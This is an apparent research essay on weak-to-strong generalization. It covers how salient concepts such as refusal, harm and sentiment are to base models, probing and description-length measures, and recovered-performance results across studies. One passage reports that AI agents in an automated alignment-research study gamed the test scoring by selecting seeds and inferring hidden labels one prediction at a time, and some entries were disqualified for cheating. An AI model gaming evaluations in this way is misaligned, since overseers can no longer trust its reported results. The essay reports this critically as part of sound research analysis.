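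Base models' behaviour fits this quite well. Pythia refused far more often once the prompt introduced a helpful and polite assistant, although many of these refusals looked more like confusion. The role seems to matter in chat models too. When Zhao and colleagues left out the tokens between the user's request and the reply, Llama 3's refusal rate on the same harmful requests dropped from 96% to 59%, and Qwen2's from 98% to 81%. But post-training always included those tokens, so the unfamiliar format could also explain the drop.

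Other results suggest that post-training builds something new. Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal directions in OLMo-3's base and chat models and found a cosine similarity of only 0.155. The base model's direction stabilized in the last stage of pretraining without moving any closer to the chat model's. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that a base model's refusal direction has limited success in making post-trained versions refuse. Kissane and colleagues found that base models can already refuse when steered in the right direction, so post-training may mainly change what steers them that way.

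This does not refute the combination account, because a rule that joins old concepts would still be new. The more important question is which concepts the new rule depends on. Reblitz-Richardson tested this on 42 matched pairs of requests by copying parts of OLMo-3's activations from one request to its partner. Copying the harm direction alone affected refusal about as much as copying the whole moral subspace, whereas moral judgement kept changing as he copied more of the subspace. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on harm and not on most other moral content, as the combination account predicts.

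However, about three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral subspace. This remainder could be the request and the role, which would fit the account, or distinctions that the model learned only in post-training, but we can't tell which from the experiment. A less thorough test on Llama also suggested that its refusals depend on moral content more broadly, so the result may not generalise.

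### Telling a combination from a missing concept

The two explanations predict different learning curves. If weak labels only have to connect concepts the model already has, a few hundred refusals should produce most of the possible improvement, as the first 0.1% of the training data did for Delphi. If the model lacks the concept, its performance should improve slowly and depend on the range of cases the labels cover.

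Transfer to new kinds of harm is probably a better test. Researchers could train a base model to refuse only requests about weapons, then ask it for help with fraud or stalking. A model that has connected refusal to a general concept of harm should refuse these too, while one that has learned a new concept from the examples should mostly refuse requests that resemble those examples. The training set would also need harmless questions about weapons, so that the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything on the subject. If the combination account is right, the model should also wrongly refuse the harmless requests that it misjudges as harmful.

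A more direct test would remove the harm direction from a base model's activations before training it on weak labels. If refusal is a combination, the model should learn it much more slowly than an unmodified model does, and more slowly than a model with a random direction removed. All of these tests need a base model whose corpus predates ChatGPT and contains no instruction data.

Weak labels might easily bring out the obvious refusals in a policy but recover little of the policy near its boundaries. Most people would refuse to help a stranger poison someone, and a model could build that refusal from common concepts of harm, request and role in older text. But a company may also want its assistant to explain how locks work but decline to help open a particular one, or to discuss drug interactions without recommending a dose. The common concepts don't determine where to draw those lines.

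## How to measure the salience of a concept

A researcher could compare the salience of refusal and sentiment by counting how many labelled examples a base model needs to learn each one. Other measures use prompts, simple classifiers fitted to a model's activations, or training labels with two possible meanings. These measures can all rank the same concepts differently, because some test whether a model has a concept and others test whether it would use that concept rather than another.

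### Accuracy on a prompt

In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains a description of the concept, a text and an instruction to label the text. A few-shot test adds some labelled examples. Both measure the percentage of texts that the model labels correctly. Neither changes the model's weights, so a high score shows that the model could already do the task.

Burns and colleagues tried prompting base models from the GPT-4 family on seven language tasks. Most model sizes did badly with either no examples or five in the prompt. On many of the tasks, though, five examples worked about as well as fine-tuning for the largest models. Weak labels in the prompt gave lower accuracy than correct ones, but the largest models still did at least as well as with ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels.

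A model that has a concept may still score low because it hasn't learned what form the answer should take. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses toy models to show that learning the format produces an early improvement, separate from learning the capability. GPT-3 probably did so much better on moral questions with examples in its prompt because the examples showed it the format.

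A high score can mislead too, because a prompt that names the concept removes the ambiguity that made the poems about the sun hard to label. Giving only labelled examples, with no description, is a better test of salience, since the model has to work out what the labels mean. (Some methods that need no human labels rely on a similar ability, predicting each label from the others.)

Burns and colleagues also conjecture that seeing similar tasks in pretraining helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning. This complicates using prompting to compare traits. A sentiment prompt looks much like a page of reviews with ratings, but an older corpus has almost nothing that looks like a list of requests marked "refuse" or "answer". A lower score on refusal could therefore come from the unfamiliar layout.

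### Linear probes and control tasks

A linear probe avoids the problem of answer format by reading the activations directly. The researcher runs labelled texts through the frozen model and saves an activation vector **h** for each, usually from the last token. The probe learns a weight vector **w** and a number *b*, and predicts that the concept applies when **w**·**h** + *b* > 0. Its score is its accuracy on texts it hasn't seen. Yao and colleagues fitted a new probe for every layer at every pretraining checkpoint, which can show when a concept becomes readable.

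The probe learns from labels, however, so it may pick up the concept from them instead of finding it in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising each word's tag. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

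A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's 97.3% is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because the network could learn almost any tagging. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points, compared with 26.0).

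Control tasks also have problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights, and concluded that this accuracy depends on the model's representations as well as on the probe. A probe can memorise the tags more easily when the model keeps track of exactly which word it has read. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed tag removes the ambiguity of real language, in which "run" can be a noun or a verb.

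Harm needs a different control, because the label applies to a whole request rather than a single word. One option is to give each topic a random label, for example by labeling every gardening question "harmful" and every chemistry question "harmless". If a probe learned this grouping as easily as it learned real harm, its accuracy on harm would be weak evidence that the model represents harm.

A linear probe can succeed on a model that has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated data that depended on two hidden variables. Probes recovered both variables almost perfectly from networks with random weights, once the networks were about 100 units wide. In the reverse test, the two variables explained about 20% of the variation in the activations of wide random networks, and 99% in networks that had learned the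 task with a penalty on large weights.

Networks of the same size trained without that penalty reached only 78%, although the ordinary probe did equally well on both kinds of network. The reverse test detects a difference that probe accuracy doesn't show. A concept might be perfectly readable and still account for very little of what a model represents. The simulation is much simpler than a language model, and the team's other experiments used images, so it is unclear how large this problem is for concepts like harm.

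### How many labels the probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how difficult it is for a probe to learn the labels as well as how accurate it becomes. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. They agree on a type of probe and a way of training it. The sender transmits the first block of labels uncompressed, and both sides train a probe on it. They use the probe's predictions to compress the next block, so a label to which the probe gave probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to send. They then retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process for the next block.

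The description length is the cost of the first block plus the cost of the probe's surprise at each later one. With *K* possible labels and blocks that end at examples *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₛ, it is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_i\left(y_{t_i+1},\dots,y_{t_{i+1}} \mid \mathbf{h}_{t_i+1},\dots,\mathbf{h}_{t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where *y* stands for the labels and *pᵢ* is the prediction of a probe that has learned from the first *tᵢ* examples. A probe that learns from few labels makes the later blocks cheap.

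Description length can correct a misleading accuracy score. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a neural-network probe got 96.3% of the random tags right but 93.7% of the real ones. The random tags took 302 kilobits to transmit, compared with 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on this layer with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

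Suppose probes for two yes-or-no concepts both reach 90% accuracy, one after 20 examples and the other after 2,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each probe performs at chance until it has enough examples, then becomes 90% accurate at once. While the probe is at chance, each label takes 1 bit to encode. After that, each label takes about 0.47 bits, as in the earlier example with "loved" and "hated".

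| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Final probe accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Examples needed | 20 | 2,000 |
| Description length of 4,000 labels | 1,887 bits | 2,938 bits |
| Description length of 100,000 labels | 46,910 bits | 47,962 bits |
| Excess description length | 10.6 bits | 1,062 bits |

A and B have the same accuracy but different description lengths, and the percentage difference in length depends on the size of the dataset. B's labels take 56% more bits than A's with 4,000 examples but only 2% more with 100,000. At the larger size, almost all of both totals comes from the 0.47 bits that each label still takes once the probes are fully trained.

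The last row of the table removes this remaining cost. Donoway and colleagues define excess description length as

$$\text{EDL} = L - n\,\ell_{\text{final}}$$

where *n* is the number of labels and ℓ_final is the finished model's average cost per new label. They designed it for fine-tuning a whole model, but the same subtraction works for a probe. In the example, B's excess is 100 times A's however large the dataset is. An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest cost that any model of that type could achieve, which researchers often don't know.

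A small excess doesn't always mean that a concept is salient. Random labels also give an excess near zero because they contain nothing to learn, so the excess can only be interpreted alongside the final accuracy. Donoway and colleagues also warn that neither description length nor the number of examples cleanly separates elicitation from teaching. Teaching a simple rule that is new to the model might take fewer labels than eliciting a complicated concept.

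### How weak labels change the activations

Burns and colleagues used probe accuracy to examine how weak supervision affects the strong student's internal representations. They compared the following procedures, averaging results over several language tasks.

| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fit a probe to the base model with correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tune the model on weak labels, then fit a probe with correct labels | 78% |
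| Fine-tune the model on correct labels | 82% |

Both probes learned from correct labels, so the extra six points come from how fine-tuning on weak labels changed the activations. Although the weak labels contained mistakes, fine-tuning on them made the correct answers easier to read from the activations and closed 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%. The second probe was also noticeably more accurate than the answers of students fine-tuned on weak labels, so the students' activations contained more information about the correct concept than their answers showed.

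This suggests that supervision itself raises salience. Weak and correct labels agree on most examples, so training on the weak ones probably strengthens many of the features the correct answers depend on. But the probes read only the final layer. The concept may already have been just as readable in a middle layer, in which case fine-tuning may only have carried it through to the final layer.

Anyone testing the second link of the hypothesis should measure salience before the student sees any weak labels. If successful weak supervision makes a concept more readable, a measurement taken afterwards could make salience look like the cause of the success when it was partly the result.

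Unlabeled text may also raise salience. Before training reward models, Burns and colleagues trained the base model to predict the conversations in the dataset, without the preference labels. This step raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received it too. The first two links predict this result, but inferring salience from PGR would be circular. The text could also have leaked information about what a good answer looks like, because some of the answers may have come from humans or stronger models.

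### Concepts that a model has but doesn't use

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes a transformer that learned one counting task in pretraining and a different one in fine-tuning. Its behaviour changed, but probes could still read the answers to the original task. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons improved its performance on the original task.

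To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its answers change, as Tigges and colleagues did when they removed the sentiment direction. Such an experiment shows that a concept matters for a given task, but not which of two concepts a model would learn to use if both fitted its training labels.

After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT sometimes relies on shared words instead of who did what to whom. For example, it concludes from "the lawyer followed the judge" that the judge followed the lawyer. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy. Even in the training data, the shortcut gives the wrong answer for 10% of the sentence pairs that share their words in this way.

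### Two concepts that fit the same labels

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, explain this by comparing how easy the two concepts are to extract. They call the concept that determines the correct label the target, *t*, and a shortcut that usually goes with it the spurious feature, *s*. The relative extractability of the target is

$$\frac{L(s)}{L(t)}$$

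where each *L* is a description length. A ratio above 1 means that the target is easier to extract. To calculate these lengths, they trained the whole network each time instead of fitting a probe to frozen activations.

They first trained small networks from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always whether the sequence contained a 2. When the target was whether it contained a 1, which is about equally easy to detect, the network learned to use the target even if the shortcut failed in only 0.1% of the training examples. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network still relied on the shortcut after many counterexamples.

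Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 pairs of targets and shortcuts. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the sentence began with certain words. For each pair, they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples that led to nearly perfect performance. Models needed fewer counterexamples when the ratio was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.50 for GPT-2. The target's own description length was much more weakly correlated with the share needed (0.44 for BERT and −0.08 for GPT-2).

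When the target was clearly easier to extract than the shortcut, the models used it even if the training data contained no counterexamples. When the target was much harder to extract, the models could rely on the shortcut instead, even though they were able to learn the target in isolation. The experiments don't establish that extractability causes this preference, because the team compared existing concepts and did not make any of them easier to extract.

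The same pattern appears in other kinds of training. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports Hermann and Lampinen's finding that image models given two equally predictive features usually favoured the one that was easier to read linearly from the untrained model. Some models even relied on a less predictive feature because it had the simpler relationship to the labels. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the comparison to training with rewards, which developers also use to make assistants.

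A rival-concept test can be run by prompting alone, without training. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gives a model labelled examples that fit two concepts, then tests it on texts where the concepts disagree. The share of answers that follow each concept directly measures the model's preference. GPT-3 took numeric labels to indicate sentiment rather than topic. Topic affects more of the web's text than sentiment does, so prevalence alone would suggest the opposite. Perhaps this is because star ratings appear next to reviews all over the web, while people seldom number topics. If so, the model learned from these implicit labels what a number next to a text usually means.

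### The measure the hypothesis needs

Weak labels always have a rival meaning, which is whatever the supervisor would say. For film reviews, this could be a reading that misses sarcasm. The hypothesis therefore depends on how easy the intended concept is to extract compared with the supervisor's mistakes and any other concept that fits the labels. Suppose that concept B in the worked example is the intended one and A is the supervisor's shortcut. A's excess description length is 0.01 times B's, so a student would probably learn the shortcut, even though probes reach 90% on both.

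Weak supervision also makes the target harder to learn than it was in Lovering and colleagues' experiments. Their labels always matched the target, so every counterexample was evidence against the shortcut. Weak labels include the supervisor's mistakes, each of which is evidence for the supervisor's way of judging. The target may therefore need to be considerably more extractable before a student prefers it, and we can't determine from their results how much more.

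Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, even though they had more capacity to fit them. This would make sense if the correct concept becomes easier to extract as models grow, while a small model's mistakes remain hard to describe. Human mistakes could be easier to describe because the pretraining corpus is full of them, and Burns and colleagues warn that future models may easily predict what a human supervisor would say. A student could then learn a common human misjudgement of a trait instead of the trait itself, even if the trait is very salient by every absolute measure.

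Relative salience also depends on the dataset, since political leaning competes with correctness in politicians' statements but hardly in science questions. A fair comparison between sentiment and refusal would need a plausible competing concept for each, such as whether a review contains positive words and whether a request mentions a dangerous subject. It would also need examples that each concept and its competitor would label differently, such as sarcastic praise or a parent asking which household chemicals are poisonous.

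Researchers could use correct labels to calculate both ratios on the base model, before any weak supervision, then check whether the trait with the lower ratio also has the lower PGR. The main difficulty is guessing the rivals in advance. If researchers overlook one that is easier to extract than the intended concept, the ratio will make the trait look more salient than it is.

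## What weak labels recover, trait by trait

The main weak-to-strong experiments each cover a few traits, using different models and training methods. None measures PGR for sentiment, factual correctness and refusal with the same models and training method, so most comparisons between traits have to be indirect.

### Language tasks, chess and preferences

Burns and colleagues had the most success with their 22 language tasks. The median PGR was above 20% even when the smallest supervisors labelled data for far larger students, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. It rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student.

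A change to the training objective raised it much further. A student normally minimises the cross-entropy (CE), a measure of mismatch, between its prediction *f* and the weak label *f*_w. Burns and colleagues added a second term:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

Here *f̂* is the student's current prediction, rounded to yes or no, and α rises early in training to 0.5 or 0.75. The second term rewards the student for keeping its answer when the weak label differs. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, adding this term raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The weak labels were the same, so the student must have contained far more knowledge of these tasks than ordinary training brought out.

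The 22 tasks include two sentiment datasets, several sets of science and general-knowledge questions, and four ETHICS datasets on moral judgement. Comparing these groups would test the third link fairly directly. However, the researchers replaced the datasets' names in their charts with randomly ordered numbers for confidentiality, so readers can't tell which results are for ethics. The median also includes the ETHICS datasets, so the contrast between language tasks and reward modelling isn't a contrast between capability and safety.

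Chess doesn't fit a simple link between how common a skill is in pretraining text and how well weak labels recover it. GPT-4's pretraining data included games by players rated 1,800 or higher, whose moves implicitly labelled good play. Yet PGR on chess puzzles was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but it fell as students grew. Some students trained by a much weaker supervisor solved fewer puzzles than the same model with no puzzle training.

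The training methods differed, though. The chess students trained on only the moves their supervisors chose, and went through the puzzles five times with no early stopping. The students on the language tasks trained on their supervisors' probabilities and went through the data at most twice, and training stopped when they agreed best with held-out weak labels. The chess students therefore had more opportunity to copy their supervisors' mistakes.

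On preferences between ChatGPT's answers, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%, even when the weak and strong models were similar in size. Passing the labels up through a chain of increasingly large models helped in chess but made no difference here.

What did help was first training the student to predict the conversations, which added 10 to 20 percentage points to PGR. The conversations included the answers that raters had ranked worst, so the text didn't directly reveal which answers were better. When the researchers also stopped training at the step that correct labels showed to be best, PGR reached 30 to 40%, similar to the results on language tasks and chess. (A real supervisor could not do this, because it would have no correct labels to check against.)

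The gain from training on extra text is a fairly direct hint that salience matters, because the weak labels stayed the same. But the gain could have come just from learning the chat format. Training another student on conversations about unrelated subjects, in the same format, would help separate the two explanations.

### How much ordinary tasks differ

EleutherAI repeated the language tasks with open models, using Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion. PGR was above zero on all 21 datasets that had a gap to recover, but it varied widely between datasets.

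Three of the four datasets without a gap came from ETHICS. Even the small model scored almost perfectly on them, but I doubt this contradicts the idea that moral judgement lags behind capabilities. The fourth dataset was OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and a model with half a billion parameters should not be almost perfect at those. The way the questions were formatted may have revealed the answers.

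EleutherAI also used the student to relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. The team expected many rounds of this to lead to the function most salient to the model, whether or not it matches the task. Two rounds did not consistently improve on the original student. The researchers suggest that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the student has learned about these tasks.

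For some capabilities, PGR is much lower than the median that Burns and colleagues reported. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a PGR of 0.218 on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension dataset from the original 22 tasks, with OPT-1.3B supervising Qwen-7B. An auxiliary loss raised PGR to 0.304.

The choice of student can matter as much as the task. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports the following average PGRs for ordinary training on weak labels, with GPT-2 as the supervisor in every case.

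| Student | Average PGR |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 3% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 17% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 30% |

The larger student did better in both families, but the smaller Qwen model beat a Llama model twice its size. A 20-point difference between two traits therefore means little if the experiments used different students.

### Chat preferences with better methods

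In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the Anthropic study in which AI agents raised PGR from 0.23 to 0.97, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also covered two capabilities. They used a Qwen1.5 chat model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion. The three tasks were choosing the better of two chat answers, checking solutions to math problems, and checking code.

Most of the methods that the researchers tuned by hand reached a PGR of only about 0.2 on chat, mathematics and code alike. So with these models, preferences were not noticeably harder to recover than capabilities. The researchers had deliberately made the tasks difficult and tried to ensure that models could not solve them by recalling memorised pretraining text. Burns and colleagues suspected that their language tasks had benefited from leakage. If so, that could explain why PGR was much higher on those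 tasks than on preferences, while the mathematics and code tasks here showed no such advantage.

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which worked for a combined 800 hours. Several of their methods used the student's existing representations to decide which weak labels to trust. One method scored each training example on four measures, including whether a classifier could predict its weak label from the base model's activations and whether similar examples had the same label, and then kept the best-scoring half. This method had a PGR of 0.75, so the base model probably already grouped chat answers in a way that reflected their quality, and ordinary training on weak labels had failed to use that grouping.

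The 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they used test scores to guide their search. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best, and some worked out the correct labels for individual examples by changing one prediction at a time. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected cheating. The best method's results on the other two tasks are better evidence, because the agents did not use those tasks to develop it. Its PGR was 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code.

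At production scale, the gain on Claude Sonnet 4 was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe the method tried there as the agents' most effective, but the technical write-up identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. The method combines the weak labels with the base model's own preference between the two answers, and on the production data this preference was too weak to correct many labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting the preference was too simple, since they had the model choose A or B in a single token.

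If they are right, the production result is weak evidence about what the model knew. The preferences of a company's raters may also be less salient to a base model than those in the public datasets. The hypothesis would predict this if the raters follow guidelines that hardly appear on the web.

Preference tasks therefore don't always resist weak labels. They do under ordinary training on ChatGPT's preference data, and under the one method that Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4. They don't in the small Qwen models when the training method makes better use of what the student model has already learned. These results all concern general chat quality, and the production test used only helpfulness data, so none of them isolates harmlessness.

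### Recognising harm and writing less toxic text

Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, tested traits closer to harmlessness, but with very old models. In their safety task, GPT-2 small supervised GPT-2 medium in telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. The training data had 6,421 unsafe prompts from two public collections and 5,047 safe ones, most or all of which ChatGPT wrote.

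The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling model 0.863, which gives a PGR of 0.025/0.138 = 0.181. The researchers then trained several supervisors on different samples of the data and combined their votes. The student's score rose slightly, to 0.754, but PGR fell to 0.174 because the supervisor had improved by more than the student. An intervention can therefore reduce PGR even when it makes the student safer.

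It isn't clear which trait this experiment measured. Ye and colleagues describe the task as classification, which would make it a test of recognising harm. But in one of their examples, the ceiling model apologises and declines a request about an adult website, while the supervisor and the student produce irrelevant sentences. The safe prompts covered subjects like music festivals and the World Bank, so a model could also do well by detecting alarming subjects without any concept of harm.

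For toxicity, Ye and colleagues trained GPT-1 and GPT-2 models to continue sentences from the web. They used only prompts and continuations that Perspective API, an automatic rating service, had scored below 0.5 for toxicity. The student learned from continuations that the weak model had written. The same service then rated the models' new continuations, with average scores of 0.259 for the weak model, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling model. Lower is better here, so both differences in the formula are negative:

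$$\text{PGR} = \frac{0.222-0.259}{0.200-0.259} = \frac{-0.037}{-0.059} \approx 0.63$$

The paper gives 0.373, but that is the share of the gap that the student did not recover (0.022/0.059). The share it did recover is 0.627, which is higher than the median for language tasks in many of Burns and colleagues' experiments, so toxicity would be one of the easier traits to recover.

This evidence isn't enough to support that conclusion. In one example, the student continues a sentence about virtual-reality sickness with a remark about being a black knight in the face of the world. A model that writes nonsense can get a low toxicity score without having learned to avoid abuse. Ye and colleagues also don't report how toxic the student's continuations were before training. The student might have started out less toxic than its supervisor, in which case the weak labels explain little of the result.

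Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained much newer models as reward models for both helpfulness and harmlessness, using three preference datasets for each trait. Llama 3.2 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 1.7B supervised Qwen3 8B. Because it used the same models for both traits, this experiment is one of the closest to the comparison that the hypothesis needs.

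A student that learned harmlessness from one dataset often hardly recognised it in another. After ordinary training on weak labels for Anthropic's harmlessness data, the Qwen student was 1.48 percentage points more accurate than its supervisor on that dataset, but only 0.52 points more accurate on another called RAIL. The same problem appeared with helpfulness, where a student trained on HelpSteer3 did well on new examples from that dataset and much worse on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Weak labels seem to bring out what one group of raters liked in addition to the general concept, and this is not specific to safety.

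Le and colleagues then added a penalty for moving the student's activations away from those of a frozen copy of the original model. When the student was trained on one helpfulness dataset and tested on another, the penalty increased its lead over its supervisor from 0.60 to 4.41 points. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of their 60 comparisons of accuracy gains and transfer. This suggests that the more general concept was already in the model and that training on weak labels had partly overwritten it. But the students had already been through post-training, so the concept may not have come from pretraining text.

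### Fairness, robustness and privacy

*Generalizing Trust* studied four traits that people often count as parts of trustworthiness. It mainly used a Pythia model with 14 million parameters to supervise one with 410 million. For each trait, it compared ordinary training, training in which only the supervisor had an extra objective for the trait, and training in which both models had that objective.

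Robustness to changes of style transferred in all three cases. The models classified the sentiment of film reviews that a program had rewritten, for example in Shakespearean English. When only the supervisor had the extra training, it scored 72% and the student scored 75%. This result is about sentiment, so it agrees with the hypothesis but isn't evidence about a safety trait.

Results were less consistent for robustness to deliberate attacks, such as misspellings chosen to fool a classifier. The student surpassed its supervisor after ordinary training. An extra training objective raised the supervisor's accuracy on attacked text from 71% to 78%, and a student trained without that objective could no longer beat it. When both models were trained with the objective, the student was ahead again, except when the supervisor had 70 million parameters.

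To test fairness, the researchers had models predict whether people in census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They measured the difference between how often a model predicted a high income for men and for women. The student became fairer than its supervisor only when its own training also penalised this difference. The improvements were as large as 3 percentage points, and accuracy fell by no more than 1.5%. But the penalty directly trains the student to reduce the difference, so the result is poor evidence that weak labels brought out a concept of fairness.

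Privacy did not transfer under any of the three methods. The researchers trained the models on emails from the energy company Enron, gave them the beginnings of some, and measured how much of the rest the models reproduced.

| Privacy protection in training | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 18% | 45% |
| Supervisor only | 14% | 44% |
| Both models | 14% | 26% |

The privacy test measured how much of its own training data each model had memorised, and larger models memorise more. The ceiling model was no more private than the small supervisor, so there was no gap to recover and PGR has no clear meaning here. The failure matters to anyone who trains a model on private emails, but it has nothing to do with how often web text labels privacy, because a model could understand that phone numbers are private and still reproduce them.

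### Comparing the results

| Trait | Supervisor and student | PGR | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, median | GPT-4 family | Often above 0.5 for the largest students; nearly 0.8 with the added loss term | Burns and colleagues |
| Chess puzzles | GPT-4 family | From about 0 to above 0.4 | Burns and colleagues |
| ChatGPT preferences | GPT-4 family | About 0.1; 0.3 to 0.4 with extra reading and ideal stopping | Burns and colleagues |
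| Reading comprehension | OPT-1.3B, Qwen-7B | 0.22 | *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* |
| Chat preferences | Qwen1.5-0.5B, Qwen3-4B | 0.23 by hand; 0.97 with agents | Wen, Qiu and colleagues |
| Checking mathematics | Qwen1.5-0.5B, Qwen3-4B | About 0.2 by hand; 0.94 with agents | Anthropic |
| Checking code | Qwen1.5-0.5B, Qwen3-4B | About 0.2 by hand; 0.47 with agents | Anthropic |
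| Recognising unsafe prompts | GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium | 0.18 | Ye and colleagues |
| Toxicity of generated text | GPT-1 and GPT-2 | 0.63 (0.373 in the paper) | Ye and colleagues |
| Fairness, robustness, privacy | Pythia-14M, Pythia-410M | Not reported | *Generalizing Trust* |

On small models with ordinary methods, PGR is close to 0.2 for reading comprehension, mathematics, code, chat preferences and recognising unsafe prompts. These figures show no lag for safety traits, but they come from different student models, so there could still be a moderate lag.

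The clearest difference is still between language tasks and preferences, because both results come from the GPT-4 family. It matters most for large models, because PGR on language tasks rose with student size while PGR on preferences stayed low. But several explanations for it don't involve salience.

### Other reasons for low recovery

Random errors in the test labels should not lower PGR on average, although noisy labels are the most obvious alternative, since two raters often disagree about which answer is better. Suppose the true scores are 70%, 78% and 90%, as in the first worked example, which gives a PGR of 0.4. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, the measured scores become 60%, 64% and 70%. The gap and the part of it that the student recovers both halve, so PGR is still 0.4. But PGR becomes less reliable, because one point of error in the student's score now moves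 it by 0.1 instead of 0.05.

Low ceilings have a similar effect. Preference benchmarks can be hard even for reward models trained in the normal way. The best of 24 models in *RMGAP* (2026) chose the right answer in only 69.97% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A ceiling like this leaves little room above a supervisor that is already better than chance. (In the same benchmark, the best scores on safety were about 7 points higher than the best score on reasoning for the standard type of reward model, so safety is not always the harder kind of preference.)

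PGR becomes meaningless when the gap is close to zero. Le and colleagues report a PGR of 1,537.5% on a harmlessness dataset and −1,315.4% on a helpfulness dataset. A student that gained 1.23 points when the gap was 0.08 points would produce the first figure. PGR therefore can't settle the comparison between helpfulness and harmlessness in their experiment, even though the models were the same.

Small gaps and noisy tests could explain a single surprising result, such as the 0.181 for unsafe prompts, but they don't explain the ChatGPT preference result well. Measurement error should raise PGR about as often as it lowers it, yet Burns and colleagues found low values for nearly every pair of models.

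Consistent preferences specific to one group of raters could produce that pattern. As with a company's policy on medical advice, the ceiling model can learn them from correct labels, but the student has nowhere to learn them from.

In a hypothetical case, a supervisor scores 60%, its student scores 62%, and a ceiling model scores 66% after training on 500 correct labels and 80% after 50,000. PGR is then 0.33 against the early ceiling but 0.1 against the final one. The ceiling's improvement from 66% to 80% probably consists largely of things the model learned from the labels. Researchers could check this by reporting the ceiling's score at several numbers of labels for each trait. If refusal had a low PGR even against a ceiling trained on a few hundred examples, and sentiment did not, the hypothesis would have much stronger support than any of these experiments provides.

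## Eliciting a concept without any labels

If refusal has a low PGR, refusal may not be salient to the model, or the ceiling model may have learned a company's policy from thousands of correct labels. Removing the labels rules out the second explanation. A base model that labels examples by itself can only use concepts it already has, and if several of them would separate the examples cleanly, it should use the most salient one. Label-free elicitation is therefore a better test of salience than weak supervision, although a person still provides some guidance by choosing the examples and writing the question.

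### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen and colleagues developed the best-known method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that a base model can easily predict from one another.

To measure this, the algorithm hides one label, shows the model all the other labelled claims, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It repeats this for every claim and adds up the logarithms:

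$$P(D) = \sum_i \log p\left(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\right)$$

Here *D* is the labelled set, *xᵢ* is a claim and *yᵢ* is its label. This sum, the mutual predictability, is high when every label follows one concept that the model can infer from the other labelled claims.

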